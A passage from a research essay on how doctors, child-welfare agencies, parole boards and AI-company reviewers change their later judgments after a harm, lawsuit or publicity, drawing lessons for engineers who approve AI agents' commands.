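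Primary care doctors who refer patients for colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, are closer to an engineer who approves commands, because they authorise something that someone else carries out. *Assessing the impact of colonoscopy complications on use of colonoscopy* (Keating, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) examined their referrals using data on 30,704 doctors and 5.4 million patients from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. About 16 per cent of the doctors had at least one patient who was hospitalised or died because of a bleed or a perforated bowel within 14 days of a colonoscopy.

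In the second quarter after such an event, colonoscopies among the doctor's other patients fell by 2.1 per cent. The average doctor in the study had 2.5 patients a quarter who had a colonoscopy, so this is about one fewer colonoscopy for every 19 doctors. Rates of mammography, which a bowel injury should not affect, did not change. The main weakness is that Keating and colleagues had to assume the doctors knew about the complication. Including doctors who did not know would make the measured effect smaller. The warfarin study has the same weakness, since it assigned each patient to the doctor who billed for most of the heart care after the event.

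### A memorable case without a harm

Some of this change may have nothing to do with guilt or blame. *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department* (Ly, 2021) studied doctors who had just diagnosed a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), a dangerous condition they had not caused. It covered 416,720 visits for shortness of breath to 104 US veterans' hospitals, where doctors tested 9.0 per cent of patients for a clot.

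In the ten days after a doctor diagnosed a clot, the doctor's rate of testing for clots was 1.4 percentage points higher than in the ten days before (confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3). This relative increase of about 15 per cent is several times larger than the changes Singh and Keating found after real complications. Clot testing did not change detectably after a doctor diagnosed a collapsed lung, nor did thyroid tests or hand X-rays after a clot diagnosis. Patients can't sue these doctors in civil court for malpractice, so fear of a lawsuit is a poor explanation for the increase.

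Availability is a better explanation, because a recent clot makes the next one easier to imagine. Ly's study can't show how doctors respond to having hurt someone, but it shows that a vivid case may be enough to lower their threshold for suspecting another. A monitor who catches a dangerous AI run just in time may likewise become more suspicious for a while, much as one who missed it might. An organisation that checks its overseers' judgment only after failures would not notice the change in the monitor who caught the run.

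It is unclear whether the extra tests were excessive. Comparing the share of tests that found a clot before and after the diagnosis wouldn't settle this, because the period before the diagnosis contains no clots by definition. The share would look higher afterwards whatever the doctor did.

### What happens when researchers assign the news at random?

A randomised trial can rule out coincidence more fully than studies of records can. Jason Doctor, a researcher at the University of Southern California, and colleagues ran one in San Diego County and published it in 2018. The 826 clinicians in the trial had prescribed opioids or other controlled drugs to 167 people who later died of an overdose. The county's medical examiner sent a randomly chosen group of the clinicians a letter telling them about the death. Clinicians in both groups had lost a patient, so the groups differed only in whether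 they received the letter.

Over the next three months, the volume of opioids that patients collected fell by 9.7 per cent more if their clinician had received the letter. Clinicians who received it were also 7 per cent less likely to start new patients on opioids (Gorman, 2018, *Doctors Modestly Cut Prescriptions After Learning of an Opioid Death*). The researchers took the modest reduction as a sign that clinicians had become more careful but had not stopped prescribing opioids.

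*Effect of Prescriber Notifications of Patient's Fatal Overdose on Opioid Prescribing* (Doctor, Stewart and colleagues, 2023) followed 809 of the clinicians for a year. Between 4 and 12 months after the letter, the extra reduction was 7.1 per cent (confidence interval 0.4 to 13.8), and the difference from the earlier figure could be due to chance. But prescribing was falling everywhere in those years. Most of the decline would have happened anyway, since the average weekly volume per clinician fell by 57 per cent in the group without letters and 60 per cent in the group with them.

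The letter reported a death and gave advice on safer prescribing. Because it came from an official, it also implied that somebody was watching. The trial therefore shows that this combination changes decisions, but not how much of the change comes from knowing about the harm. An AI company that sends its reviewers an incident report with instructions would have the same trouble separating the effects.

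### How long do the changes last?

Researchers often describe these effects as brief, and some clearly are. Others last as long as anyone has looked.

| Study | Event | Change in later decisions | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh | Complication in a birth | 0.1 to 2.4 points more switching to the other delivery method | The next birth only |
| Ly | Diagnosis of a lung clot | Testing up by 1.4 points | Clear for 10 days, uncertain after that |
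| Keating and colleagues | Serious colonoscopy complication | Colonoscopies down by 2.1 per cent | Clear only in the second quarter |
| *Adverse perinatal events and subsequent cesarean rate* | Death or lasting injury of a baby | Caesareans up from 21.0 to 28.7 per cent | Averaged over the next 50 births, the whole period measured |
| Choudhry and colleagues | Major bleed on warfarin | Odds of prescribing down by 21 to 40 per cent | The whole year measured |
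| Doctor and colleagues | Letter about a fatal overdose | Opioid volume down by 9.7 per cent, then 7.1 per cent | The whole year measured |

Singh's study provides the strongest evidence for a short-lived effect. Li and Colby report that only the most recent delivery influenced the choice, and that its influence disappeared when the two births were more than 72 hours apart.

Ly's result is weaker evidence that the change is brief. Ly found no statistically significant increase in any ten-day period after the first, but the confidence intervals were wide enough to include an increase as large as the initial one. Over the full 60 days after the diagnosis, testing averaged 0.87 points more than in the 60 days before. If the increase had stopped after ten days, the average increase would have been about 0.23 points. The baselines differ slightly, so the comparison is rough, but doctors probably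 kept testing somewhat more than usual for weeks.

The timing of the drop in Keating's study is hard to interpret because patients often have a colonoscopy months after a doctor recommends it. A drop in the second quarter may reflect recommendations that doctors withheld in the first few weeks.

Severity may explain part of the variation. Singh's complications included tears and umbilical cord problems, which obstetricians see often, while the 1999 study counted only deaths and disasters. The obstetricians in that study averaged about ten deliveries a month, so their 50 deliveries took about five months. *The impact of medical errors on physician behavior* (Shurtz, 2013) found an even longer effect among obstetricians whose errors led to malpractice litigation. Their caesarean rates jumped by 4 per cent after the error and were 8 per cent higher two and a half years later. The litigation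 may have contributed to that, but it doesn't always have a lasting effect. In *Fear and Defensive Medicine*, a study of lawsuits against doctors in a Chinese city, the changes faded within ten weeks.

The hot stove effect may also contribute. An obstetrician must deliver the next baby either vaginally or by cesarean, and learns within hours how it went, but a doctor who stops prescribing warfarin sees no new patients do well on it. That would explain why the response to a bleed was still present after a year, though Choudhry and colleagues did not test this explanation.

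### Is the new behaviour better?

The opioid trial is the best evidence that clinicians can learn something useful from a harm. A patient who dies of an overdose stops coming to appointments, and the prescriber may assume that the patient has moved or found another doctor. Clinicians who see only the patients who return will underestimate the risk. In the trial, clinicians who learned of a death by letter moderately reduced their opioid prescribing, at a time when many experts thought US doctors were prescribing too much.

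Less experienced clinicians may also be right to change more, because one event adds more to a short record than to a long one. Keating's results fit this, since doctors younger than about 50 reduced colonoscopies by 5.1 per cent in the second quarter, while older doctors did not change detectably. But Singh found that more experienced obstetricians switched more often, so experience doesn't reliably protect against overreaction.

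Other evidence suggests that many of these changes do not come from learning. An unexpected death should teach a doctor more than an expected one, because the doctor had already accounted for the risk of an expected death. In the 2019 conference paper, Singh found that physicians treated later patients more intensively after an adverse event, and by the same amount whether or not the event was expected. After a death, they were also more likely to send the next patient to intensive care, regardless of either patient's condition.

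Another test of learning is whether colleagues who had no part in the harm also change. Keating and colleagues looked at other primary care doctors in the same practices and found no detectable reduction in their colonoscopies. Either the doctors involved overreacted or nobody told the others, and the billing data can't distinguish the two. News of a harm does seem to spread in some hospitals. Patient Safety Solutions recalls that rates of vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean would plummet when an obstetrician had a patient whose uterus ruptured, or heard of one. This is an anecdote, and a whole department that changes together may be overreacting rather than learning.

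Later patients may do worse when clinicians change their practice after a harm. Li and Colby report that in Singh's data, switching after a complication was associated with a slightly higher risk of death for the mother or baby, fewer discharges home and more outpatient visits. Nobody measured the outcomes for warfarin, but about 92 per cent of the patients whom doctors saw after an earlier patient's bleed were at high risk of stroke under the guidelines of the time, so most of those who went without warfarin had probably missed a treatment they needed. Their doctors may have felt they were being careful, but in avoiding another bleed like the one they remembered, they left these patients at greater risk of stroke.

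The opioid trials can't show whether patients were better off either, because they counted prescriptions, not overdoses or untreated pain. Like the studies of warfarin and colonoscopy, they also can't distinguish a change in threshold from a change in sensitivity.

Clear instructions can influence what clinicians do after learning that a patient has died of an overdose. *A randomized trial looking at planning prompts to reduce opioid prescribing* (Doctor, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of the overdose letter with 541 clinicians in Los Angeles County. One was the standard letter, and the other added an "if/when-then" plan, which ties a specific action to a specific situation. The plan asked clinicians to keep the letter's recommendations at hand for the next patient who came in with pain. The version with the plan reduced the volume of opioids prescribed by 12.9 per cent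 more than the standard letter. Among the few clinicians who had lost more than one patient, the difference was 31 per cent.

An engineer whose approval led to deleted records might use an equivalent plan, such as "If a command deletes data, then check for a backup before approving it." This directs the engineer's extra caution at commands like the one that went wrong. An engineer told only to "be more careful" would have to decide what to be careful about, and would find it easiest to be more careful about everything.

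### Recent studies, and harm that involves AI advice

In two 2026 studies, clinicians described how a harm had changed their practice. In *The impact of patient death and suicide on mental health professionals*, staff said they became more averse to risk and avoided high-risk cases, especially after a suicide. Transplant surgeons described a more balanced response in *The impact of perioperative adverse events on kidney transplant surgeons*. They tried not to overcorrect after a single event but looked for patterns that suggested a wider problem, and some began to explain risks to patients more formally. Both studies rely on self-reports, which may be sincere but wrong. Singh's obstetricians, for example, had no obvious way to notice a change of one or two percentage points in their own choices.

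No known study follows clinicians after AI advice contributed to an injury. Such a study would need more than ordinary medical records. Suppose a tool advises against a scan, the clinician agrees, and the patient dies of a bleed that the scan would have found. The clinician might then order more scans for everyone, or might overrule the tool more often, including when it correctly recommends a scan. A record that a scan took place doesn't show which of these happened. Researchers would also need to know what the tool had advised and, ideally, what the clinician thought before seeing the advice.

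Companies that use AI agents may already have much of this information, because an approval log can record each proposed command and the engineer's decision. Like Choudhry and colleagues, they could compare an engineer's decisions just before a harm with those in the months after it, using decisions about an unrelated type of command as a check.

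## How do blame, lawsuits and publicity change later decisions?

A clinician whose patient comes to harm often has to deal with both the injury and questions about who caused it. The studies of prescriptions and deliveries and the trial of overdose letters can't separate their effects on later decisions. The distinction matters to anyone who manages overseers, because an organisation can't undo a harm but can decide whom to hold responsible, and for what.

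Blame changes how much each kind of error hurts the overseer personally. The overseer in the earlier example has a d′ of 2 and a best threshold of 1.0. If that overseer fears losing the job after another miss and privately doubles the weight of misses, the threshold that seems best drops to about 0.65. Over 10,000 cases, misses fall from 16 to 9, but false alarms rise from 1,571 to about 2,540. If the organisation still counts a miss as 99 false alarms, the change makes the overall result worse, because preventing those misses is worth about 690 false alarms and the lower threshold adds about 970.

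The same fear would improve the decisions of an overseer who had been giving misses only half the weight they deserve.

### Doctors accused of malpractice

Lawsuits help to separate the effects of blame from the effects of harm because they usually come well after the injury. NBER's *Malpractice Allegations Alter Practice Patterns of Emergency Department Doctors* (2021) summarises a study by Caitlin Carroll, David Cutler and Anupam Jena, who examined the records of every emergency physician in Florida from 2005 to 2013. A quarter of the physicians faced at least one malpractice allegation, typically more than a year after the alleged injury. A change in a doctor's practice that starts when the allegation is made is therefore probably a response to the allegation, unless the doctor only then learned of the injury.

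After an allegation, the accused doctors oversaw about 75 fewer discharges a quarter, a fall of 9 per cent. They were no more likely than other doctors to retire, so they must have worked fewer hours or seen fewer patients per shift. Their treatment also became more expensive, mostly because they ordered more laboratory tests. The increase per patient was 4 per cent in the 2021 summary and 5 per cent in the researchers' 2024 revision.

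After doctors were sued, costs rose for all kinds of patients. If the doctors had been learning from a particular mistake, their practice should have changed most with patients who resembled the one who sued. Costs also rose as much after claims that ended without payment as after claims that led to large settlements, although a large settlement is usually stronger evidence of a mistake. Doctors don't know how a claim will end when it arrives, which may explain why their first reactions were alike. Carroll, Cutler and Jena consider the pattern consistent with defensive practice but not proof of it, because they could not observe whether the extra tests improved anyone's health.

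A second study found almost none of this. *Emergency Physician Practice Changes After Being Named in a Malpractice Claim* (2020) compared 65 accused physicians with 140 colleagues who worked in the same emergency departments at the same time. According to NEJM Clinician, the data covered about 1.7 million visits, from 12 months before each claim to up to 23 months after it. The study found no significant change in how often the accused physicians admitted patients, how much billable work they did per visit or per hour, or how long their discharged patients stayed. Their patient ratings improved by 6.5 percentile ranks (95 per cent confidence interval, 0.7 to 12.4), and by 10.5 ranks among physicians accused of failing to diagnose something.

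The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. A doctor who works fewer shifts after a claim sees fewer patients in total, as in Florida, but the second study measured work per visit and per hour, which may not change. Extra blood tests would raise the hospital's costs without adding much to the physician's own billable work. The second study was also much smaller, so it could have missed a change of 5 per cent. Its comparison group worked alongside the accused doctors, so if a lawsuit makes the whole department nervous and everyone orders more tests, the difference between the groups shrinks.

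A doctor accused of malpractice may respond by seeing fewer patients, ordering more tests and being more pleasant, which helps protect the doctor if angry patients are more likely to sue. Similarly, an engineer whose company blamed them for approving a harmful command might take fewer approval shifts, request extra checks on every command and write longer explanations. A manager who tracked only the share of commands the engineer blocked would not see these changes.

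### Child protection after a publicised death

Child-protection investigators decide whether to take children away from their homes. They can make two kinds of error: a miss, where they leave a child with parents who then hurt the child, and a false alarm, where they remove a child who was safe. A false alarm can itself be traumatic, but misses are more likely to become front-page news.

Nixzmary Brown, a seven-year-old in Brooklyn, died after a beating in January 2006. New York City's child welfare agency had investigated her family after two reports the previous year and left her at home. The *New York Post* put the story on its front page for nine days in a row, and within a week the agency had disciplined six workers. *Government Reactions to Tragedy* (Heath, 2023) reports that the city removed 3,876 children from their homes in 2006, twice as many as in 2005, and that removals stayed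 almost as high for five years. More than 50 children known to the agency have died every year since 2011, and none of those deaths had a comparable effect.

To find out whether New York was typical, Heath searched the archives of 108 local US newspapers from 1999 to 2019 and identified 60 occasions when coverage of children's deaths from maltreatment was unusually heavy. Over the next two years, child welfare agencies in those places took 19 per cent more children under ten from their homes for the first time, compared with places without recent coverage of this kind. Reports from the public barely increased, so most of the change came from decisions inside the agencies.

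Removals rose by 23 per cent when at least one story appeared in a newspaper's first five pages. When coverage was just as heavy but stayed further back, they rose by 6 per cent, which could be chance. Whether a story reaches those early pages depends partly on luck, since none of the 60 occasions fell in the same month as a mass shooting or a local team playing in a national final.

Heath argues that agencies respond mainly to scrutiny, not to information. About three children die of maltreatment every month in the average state, so by Bayes' rule one more death should hardly change an investigator's estimate of the base rate. This argument is strong, but it doesn't completely isolate the effect of blame, because publicity also spreads information. An investigator in another office may never hear of a death that the newspapers ignore.

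Publicity also changes investigators' rules and resources. After Nixzmary's death, New York hired staff, changed its policy on investigations and found another $16 million, and *Media coverage of agency related child maltreatment fatalities* links heavy coverage to new state laws. The 19 per cent increase therefore reflects both new rules and changes in individual judgment. Heath followed whole agencies rather than the investigator who had closed the dead child's case, and that investigator's response could be much larger or quite different.

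It is unclear whether the extra removals were justified. Removals rose by 30 per cent among the tenth of investigated children whom a statistical model rated most at risk, and did not rise among the four lowest-risk tenths. Careful targeting could explain this pattern, but a lower threshold for removal could produce much the same one. Only about 5 per cent of investigations end in a removal, so many of the children just below the old threshold would also have been in the top tenth. Courts later ended the parents' rights in a smaller share of removals than before. This suggests the additional children were at lower risk than those whom agencies would have removed anyway, although the judges may have changed their own standards.

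Some children did benefit. Among those on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, Heath found that hospital stays involving an injury fell by 9.5 per cent, or about one stay for every six extra removals. This is some evidence that surges in removals make children safer, although Richard Wexler, who campaigns against unnecessary removals, said in The Appeal that there is "absolutely no evidence" that they do. Heath found no detectable fall in child deaths, which supports Wexler's view. Rutgers' *No link between foster care entry rates and child maltreatment deaths* describes a separate study that also found no connection between the two.

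Removals rose by about 13 per 10,000 Black children and 4 per 10,000 White children. The percentage increases were similar because agencies already removed Black children about twice as often. But in the middle of the risk range, removals rose about ten times as much for Black children as for White children with similar predicted risk, and the earlier difference in removal rates can't easily explain that gap. Scrutiny may have made investigators rely more on stereotypes, which would reduce their sensitivity while their threshold for removal was falling.

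*The Impact of Placing Adolescent Males into Foster Care on Education* (Warburton, Warburton and colleagues, 2014) found that taking boys aged 16 to 18 into care in Canada prevented or delayed high-school graduation and made them more likely to need income assistance. According to Heath, the evidence includes a surge in removals after one publicised death.

Some reactions to publicity are brief. *Media Reports of Child Deaths and the Relationship to Foster Care Entries* (Yelderman, Wood and Summers, 2021) found that fewer children left foster care in months with more news stories about child deaths, but that departures rose a month later. Some workers may have put off risky decisions until the attention passed. Other reactions may last for years. In England, the share of children in care rose from 54 per 10,000 in 2008 to 62 in 2017. A literature review for the Nuffield Foundation (2020)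 mentions the widely reported death of Peter Connelly, a toddler, as one suggested cause, but a rise over nine years could have many others.

### Parole boards and courts

Officials who release prisoners can also face blame for crimes those prisoners later commit. In December 2010 Dominic Cinelli, who was on parole from a life sentence, killed a police officer in Massachusetts. Five members of the state's parole board resigned within weeks, and the state granted parole to far fewer prisoners the following year. Most of the people who had made the decision were gone by then, so the drop is weak evidence of how the experience changes an individual's judgment. It may instead reflect caution among their successors, who knew why the posts were vacant.

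Research on sentencing measures publicity more precisely, but it doesn't measure personal responsibility. Two studies cited by Heath link media coverage of crime to harsher sentences. In one, Arnaud Philippe and Aurélie Ouss found that sentences in French jury trials were about three months longer when television news had covered crime just before the verdict. The stories were about other crimes, for which the jurors bore no responsibility. Availability, the tendency to give more weight to what comes easily to mind, explains this better than fear of blame does, and may also partly explain what happens in child protection.

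### OpenAI's rule for telling the police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had flagged and banned the suspect's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier without telling the police. Few other cases have such a detailed public record of an AI company's reviewers seeing a warning before a harm, and of the company changing its rule for such warnings.

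Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether it broke the company's policies and whether to involve the police. The company banned the account but, O'Leary (2026) wrote, "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which its rule for police referrals required.

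Israel National News, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, says that some employees urged OpenAI to notify the Canadian authorities but its leaders decided against it. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a critical article by a US law firm, says that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the account. British Columbia makes a similar allegation in a lawsuit filed on 21 September 2026, but Sharma (2026) emphasises in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has tested it.

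If the allegation is true, the reviewers who spoke up recognised the risk but lacked the power to act on it. Their involvement in the harm was very different from that of a colleague who read the same messages and saw nothing urgent. No public evidence shows how either kind of reviewer judges cases now. Those who spoke up may trust their suspicions more, or they may see no point in raising them.

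In 2025, OpenAI's reviewers could refer a user to the police if the user posed an "imminent threat" to others, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) still requires an "imminent and credible risk", but reviewers may now find one even if the user never mentions a target, a method or a time. Mental health and behavioural experts also help with difficult cases. The looser criteria lower the threshold for referral, while the experts may help reviewers tell real threats from false ones. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the banned account if it were discovered today.

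By the company's account, some of this work began before the shooting. In a letter written 16 days after it, O'Leary said the company had begun refining the criteria with experts "several months ago". The commitments that clearly came afterwards are narrower. They include a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who open new accounts, and periodic checks of the thresholds in the automated systems.

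OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 but gave no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Even if an earlier figure showed an increase, the cause could be the new criteria, better automated detection, more dangerous users, or reviewers who had become more suspicious. To isolate a change in the reviewers, the company would need to compare their decisions on similar cases, under the same written rule, before and after the shooting.

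False alarms are also hard to count here. One referral led Brazilian police to a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and says investigators received only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. The public record doesn't show whether the referral prevented a murder or was a serious mistake. According to Edelson, OpenAI has argued that too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrive unannounced.

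The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge press companies to avoid only one kind of error, failing to refer a user to the police. Sharma counts 38 such lawsuits in the same US federal court. British Columbia's complaint relies on a 1976 California ruling about a psychotherapist to argue that OpenAI had a duty to warn the police. If courts accept the argument, companies will pay for the referrals they fail to make, while users will bear much of the harm from mistaken ones. That would give companies a financial reason to set the threshold for referrals too low.

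David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said that "these companies cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds," particularly when they face no consequences for failing to meet them (Osman, 2026, *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols in the wake of the Tumbler Ridge*). A public rule could take both errors into account. It would also protect individual reviewers, who could show that they had followed it.

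### Blame without control

British Columbia is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, not the reviewers. In other cases the blame falls on the person closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator with little control over an automated system may similarly absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

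In the best-known case since then, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg on the night of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down, and investigators concluded that a mobile phone had distracted her. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber kept the manufacturer's emergency braking switched off while its own system was driving, and a few months before the crash it had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one.

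The Board named the driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor supervision of its drivers and inadequate safety culture as contributing factors. Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and in 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

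The case fits Elish's idea only in part. Vasquez could brake and steer, and the Board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But Vasquez did not choose to work alone, or to depend on software that could fail to recognise a pedestrian. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it put two people in each car, which addressed a weakness that punishing one driver could not fix.

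*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether overseers feel less responsible when they have less control. Its 274 participants watched videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten emergencies, they had seven seconds to choose an action or reject all the options. An AI system gave some participants all six possible actions and limited others to four, two or one. The last emergency ended in a crash whatever the participant did.

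Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash than the other groups did, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility hardly differed between the groups, so participants with one option did not appear to shift responsibility to the company that built the system. They also made better decisions in the first nine emergencies, because the AI had always left them the right action. Participants with two options did no better than those with six. An organisation may therefore have to choose between fewer errors and an overseer who feels responsible for them.

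In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, participants could reject every action, but almost none did. The researchers suggest that participants didn't see rejection as a real choice, because it could not save the drone. An engineer who must either approve an agent's command or miss a deadline may feel the same way about rejecting it. The experiment cannot show how harm affects later decisions, because the guaranteed crash came last and nobody was hurt. But it does suggest how an overseer could become resentful after a real harm, if an investigation holds them fully responsible for a decision in which they felt they had no real choice.

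### How jurors judge a radiologist who disagrees with AI

Overseers may also change their decisions because they expect blame. In a 2025 study, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked 1,334 people to act as jurors. Each read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In some versions an AI tool had also missed the problem, and in others the tool had found it but the radiologist had disagreed.

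| What the AI tool did | Jurors who sided with the patient: brain bleed | Jurors who sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI tool | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It missed the problem too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It found the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Jurors judged the radiologist considerably more harshly for disagreeing with a tool that turned out to be right, but agreeing with a tool that turned out to be wrong gave the radiologist little protection. The harsher judgment is partly reasonable, because a radiologist who dismisses a correct warning has ignored relevant evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the tool raises false alarms. When the researchers gave jurors that information in the brain-bleed case, the share who sided with the patient fell to just under half.

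All of these radiologists had missed something, and none had sent a healthy patient for a needless biopsy because of a false alarm, so the study can't show whether jurors would punish that error as severely. A radiologist who has read about the results might still decide that overruling a warning is too dangerous. This would reduce misses at first, but the radiologist would also repeat the tool's false alarms instead of catching them. An organisation that wants independent judgment should therefore record the tool's error rates and the radiologist's reasons at the time of each decision, so that a jury can later consider them as well as the outcome.

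### What accountability is good for

Removing all blame would also cause problems. Heath's hospital data suggest that scrutiny can make officials protect people they had been neglecting. An overseer who approves everything without reading it has little reason to stop if nobody questions the approvals. People injured by a system are entitled to an explanation, and often to compensation, even if providing either makes staff more cautious.

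Accountability can also make people check automated advice more carefully. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with students who performed simulated flight tasks using an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors from trusting the aid too much. Holding students accountable for their response times did not reduce these errors. A company that judges its engineers mainly by how fast they clear the approval queue is therefore unlikely to get careful checking.

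What people are held accountable for matters as much as whether they are held accountable. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and concluded that accountability is most likely to improve thinking when people know in advance that they will have to explain how they decided, to an audience whose views they don't know. People who are held accountable only after deciding tend to justify what they decided. Lawsuits and newspaper campaigns come after the decision and start from a bad outcome, so they are poorly suited to improving judgment, even if they are necessary for other reasons.

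For the engineer who approved the deletion of patient records, this means asking whether the engineer checked for a backup, and asking the same about a sample of approvals that caused no harm. Non-punitive incident reviews rest on a similar idea. Reviewers should also question the manager who decided how many commands an engineer has to approve in an hour, because the engineer can't make that decision safer by being more careful.

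## How distressed do clinicians become, and do they leave?

Harm to a patient can affect a clinician's work even without a lawsuit or press coverage. A surgeon who lies awake replaying an operation may judge the next patient less well, and a surgeon who resigns takes years of experience out of the hospital. Surveys suggest that distress after a harm is very common, but there is much less evidence that it leads to more mistakes or to resignations.

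### How common is distress?

*Second victim syndrome in surgeons* (Bryan, Ketley and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 36 studies of surgeons after adverse events. The table gives some of the pooled rates.

| What surgeons reported | Pooled rate | 95% confidence interval | Studies | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 56.3% | 45.8 to 66.3% | 10 | 99.2% |
| Guilt | 53.8% | 41.3 to 65.8% | 10 | 98.7% |
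| Disturbed sleep | 50.5% | 38.4 to 62.5% | 10 | 99.4% |
| Lost confidence or self-esteem | 35.8% | 21.2 to 54.0% | 7 | 99.3% |
| An urge to leave the profession | 19.6% | 7.2 to 43.9% | 3 | 93.9% |
| Impaired performance at work | 12.8% | 8.1 to 19.9% | 2 | 0.0% |

These numbers are rough estimates, as the last column shows. It gives I², the share of the variation between studies that chance does not explain. An I² of 99 per cent means that nearly all the variation comes from differences in whom the researchers asked, what had happened to the patients and how the questions were worded. The confidence interval describes uncertainty about an average across these very different studies, so the rate at any one hospital could lie far outside it. The I² of zero for impaired performance is weak evidence that the studies agree, because it comes from two studies with 197 surgeons between them.

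Most of the 36 studies were one-time surveys of volunteers, with response rates from 10 to 98 per cent. Surgeons who are still upset have more reason to reply. Bryan and colleagues also did not require studies to have a comparison group, and without one we cannot tell how many surgeons would have been anxious or sleeping badly anyway.

Two surveys in Asia show how much the method can affect estimates of distress, and either one read alone would be misleading. For *The second victim phenomenon in Japan*, Aikawa, Tomooka and colleagues (2026) emailed 18,266 members of professional mailing lists and received 884 usable replies (4.8 per cent). Of those who replied, 78.1 per cent had reacted badly to a safety incident in some way. For *The Effect of Second-Victim-Related Distress and Support on Work-Related Outcomes*, Kamaruzaman, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) drew a random sample from staff lists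 at three Malaysian hospitals, and 4.9 per cent of the 733 participants met the cut-off for distress. The Malaysian cut-off was much stricter because it required strong average agreement across a set of symptoms, while the Japanese survey counted any reaction. The Malaysian team also excluded people who declared a psychiatric illness.

Rates also tend to be lower when researchers use scales that have been checked against clinical diagnoses. In a Dutch study of 292 orthopaedic surgeons that Bryan and colleagues include, 8.3 per cent scored as anxious and 4.8 per cent as depressed, compared with about 6 and 3 per cent of the general population. Differences that small could be due to chance in a sample of this size. A surgeon who recalls feeling anxious after a death is usually describing a normal reaction, whereas the scale is meant to identify people who may need treatment.

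Rates of post-traumatic stress measured with validated scales range from 0.3 to 36.2 per cent. The lowest comes from the same Dutch study, in which one surgeon screened positive on a test with ten yes-or-no questions. The highest comes from 47 British general and vascular surgeons, 17 of whom scored above 19 on a different scale. Scores above 19 indicate stress of clinical concern, which is a looser standard than a probable diagnosis. Among 167 British surgical trainees, 13.7 per cent scored high enough to suggest an acute stress disorder or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

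Reported rates of distress vary partly because studies use different denominators. *Secondary Traumatic Stress and Moral Injury in Maternity Care Providers* (2022) describes a survey of 683 Dutch gynaecologists, 13 per cent of whom had experienced a traumatic event at work. About 12 per cent of that group had PTSD, or 1.5 per cent of everyone surveyed. The 12 per cent figure is more relevant to an AI company estimating how many engineers involved in a harm may need treatment.

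It is unclear whether people suffer more when they think the harm was their own fault. Several studies in the meta-analysis found more anxiety, worse sleep and more post-traumatic stress after an error than after a known complication, but others found no difference. In interviews, surgeons said complications were easier to accept because anyone who operates will have some. An overseer who misses 16 harmful cases in 10,000 while using the best possible threshold could take the same view, if someone has told them that 16 is the expected number.

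### How long does it last?

Most clinicians say they recover within weeks or months. In *Prevalence of second victims, risk factors and support strategies* (2021), a survey of young German doctors in internal medicine, 72 per cent of those affected said they had fully recovered within a month. Bryan and colleagues report that 74 per cent of 467 US urologists said the emotional effects had lasted less than six months, but 13 per cent still had symptoms after a year. Physical symptoms usually passed within a month. In Japan, 13.9 per cent took more than a year to recover and 9.7 per cent said their symptoms had persisted.

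Respondents reported these durations from memory. Aikawa and colleagues asked about the most memorable incident in careers that averaged 26 years, and people are more likely to choose an incident that distressed them for a long time.

Hypervigilance, a state of constant alertness, seems to last longest. *Duration of second victim symptoms* (Vanhaecht, Seys and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 4,369 doctors and nurses at 32 Dutch hospitals. Of these, 53.0 per cent recalled hypervigilance lasting more than a month, and 23.6 per cent recalled it lasting more than six months. Flashbacks lasted more than six months for 8.7 per cent, doubts about their knowledge and skill for 8.1 per cent, and trouble sleeping for 2.8 per cent.

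Hypervigilance also depended less than flashbacks did on what happened to the patient. Among doctors, flashbacks lasting more than a month were three times as common after a death as after an incident that hurt nobody (34.9 against 11.2 per cent). Long-lasting hypervigilance was only somewhat more common after a death (59.5 against 43.2 per cent). A near miss may therefore leave an overseer on edge for weeks, even if nobody thinks to offer help.

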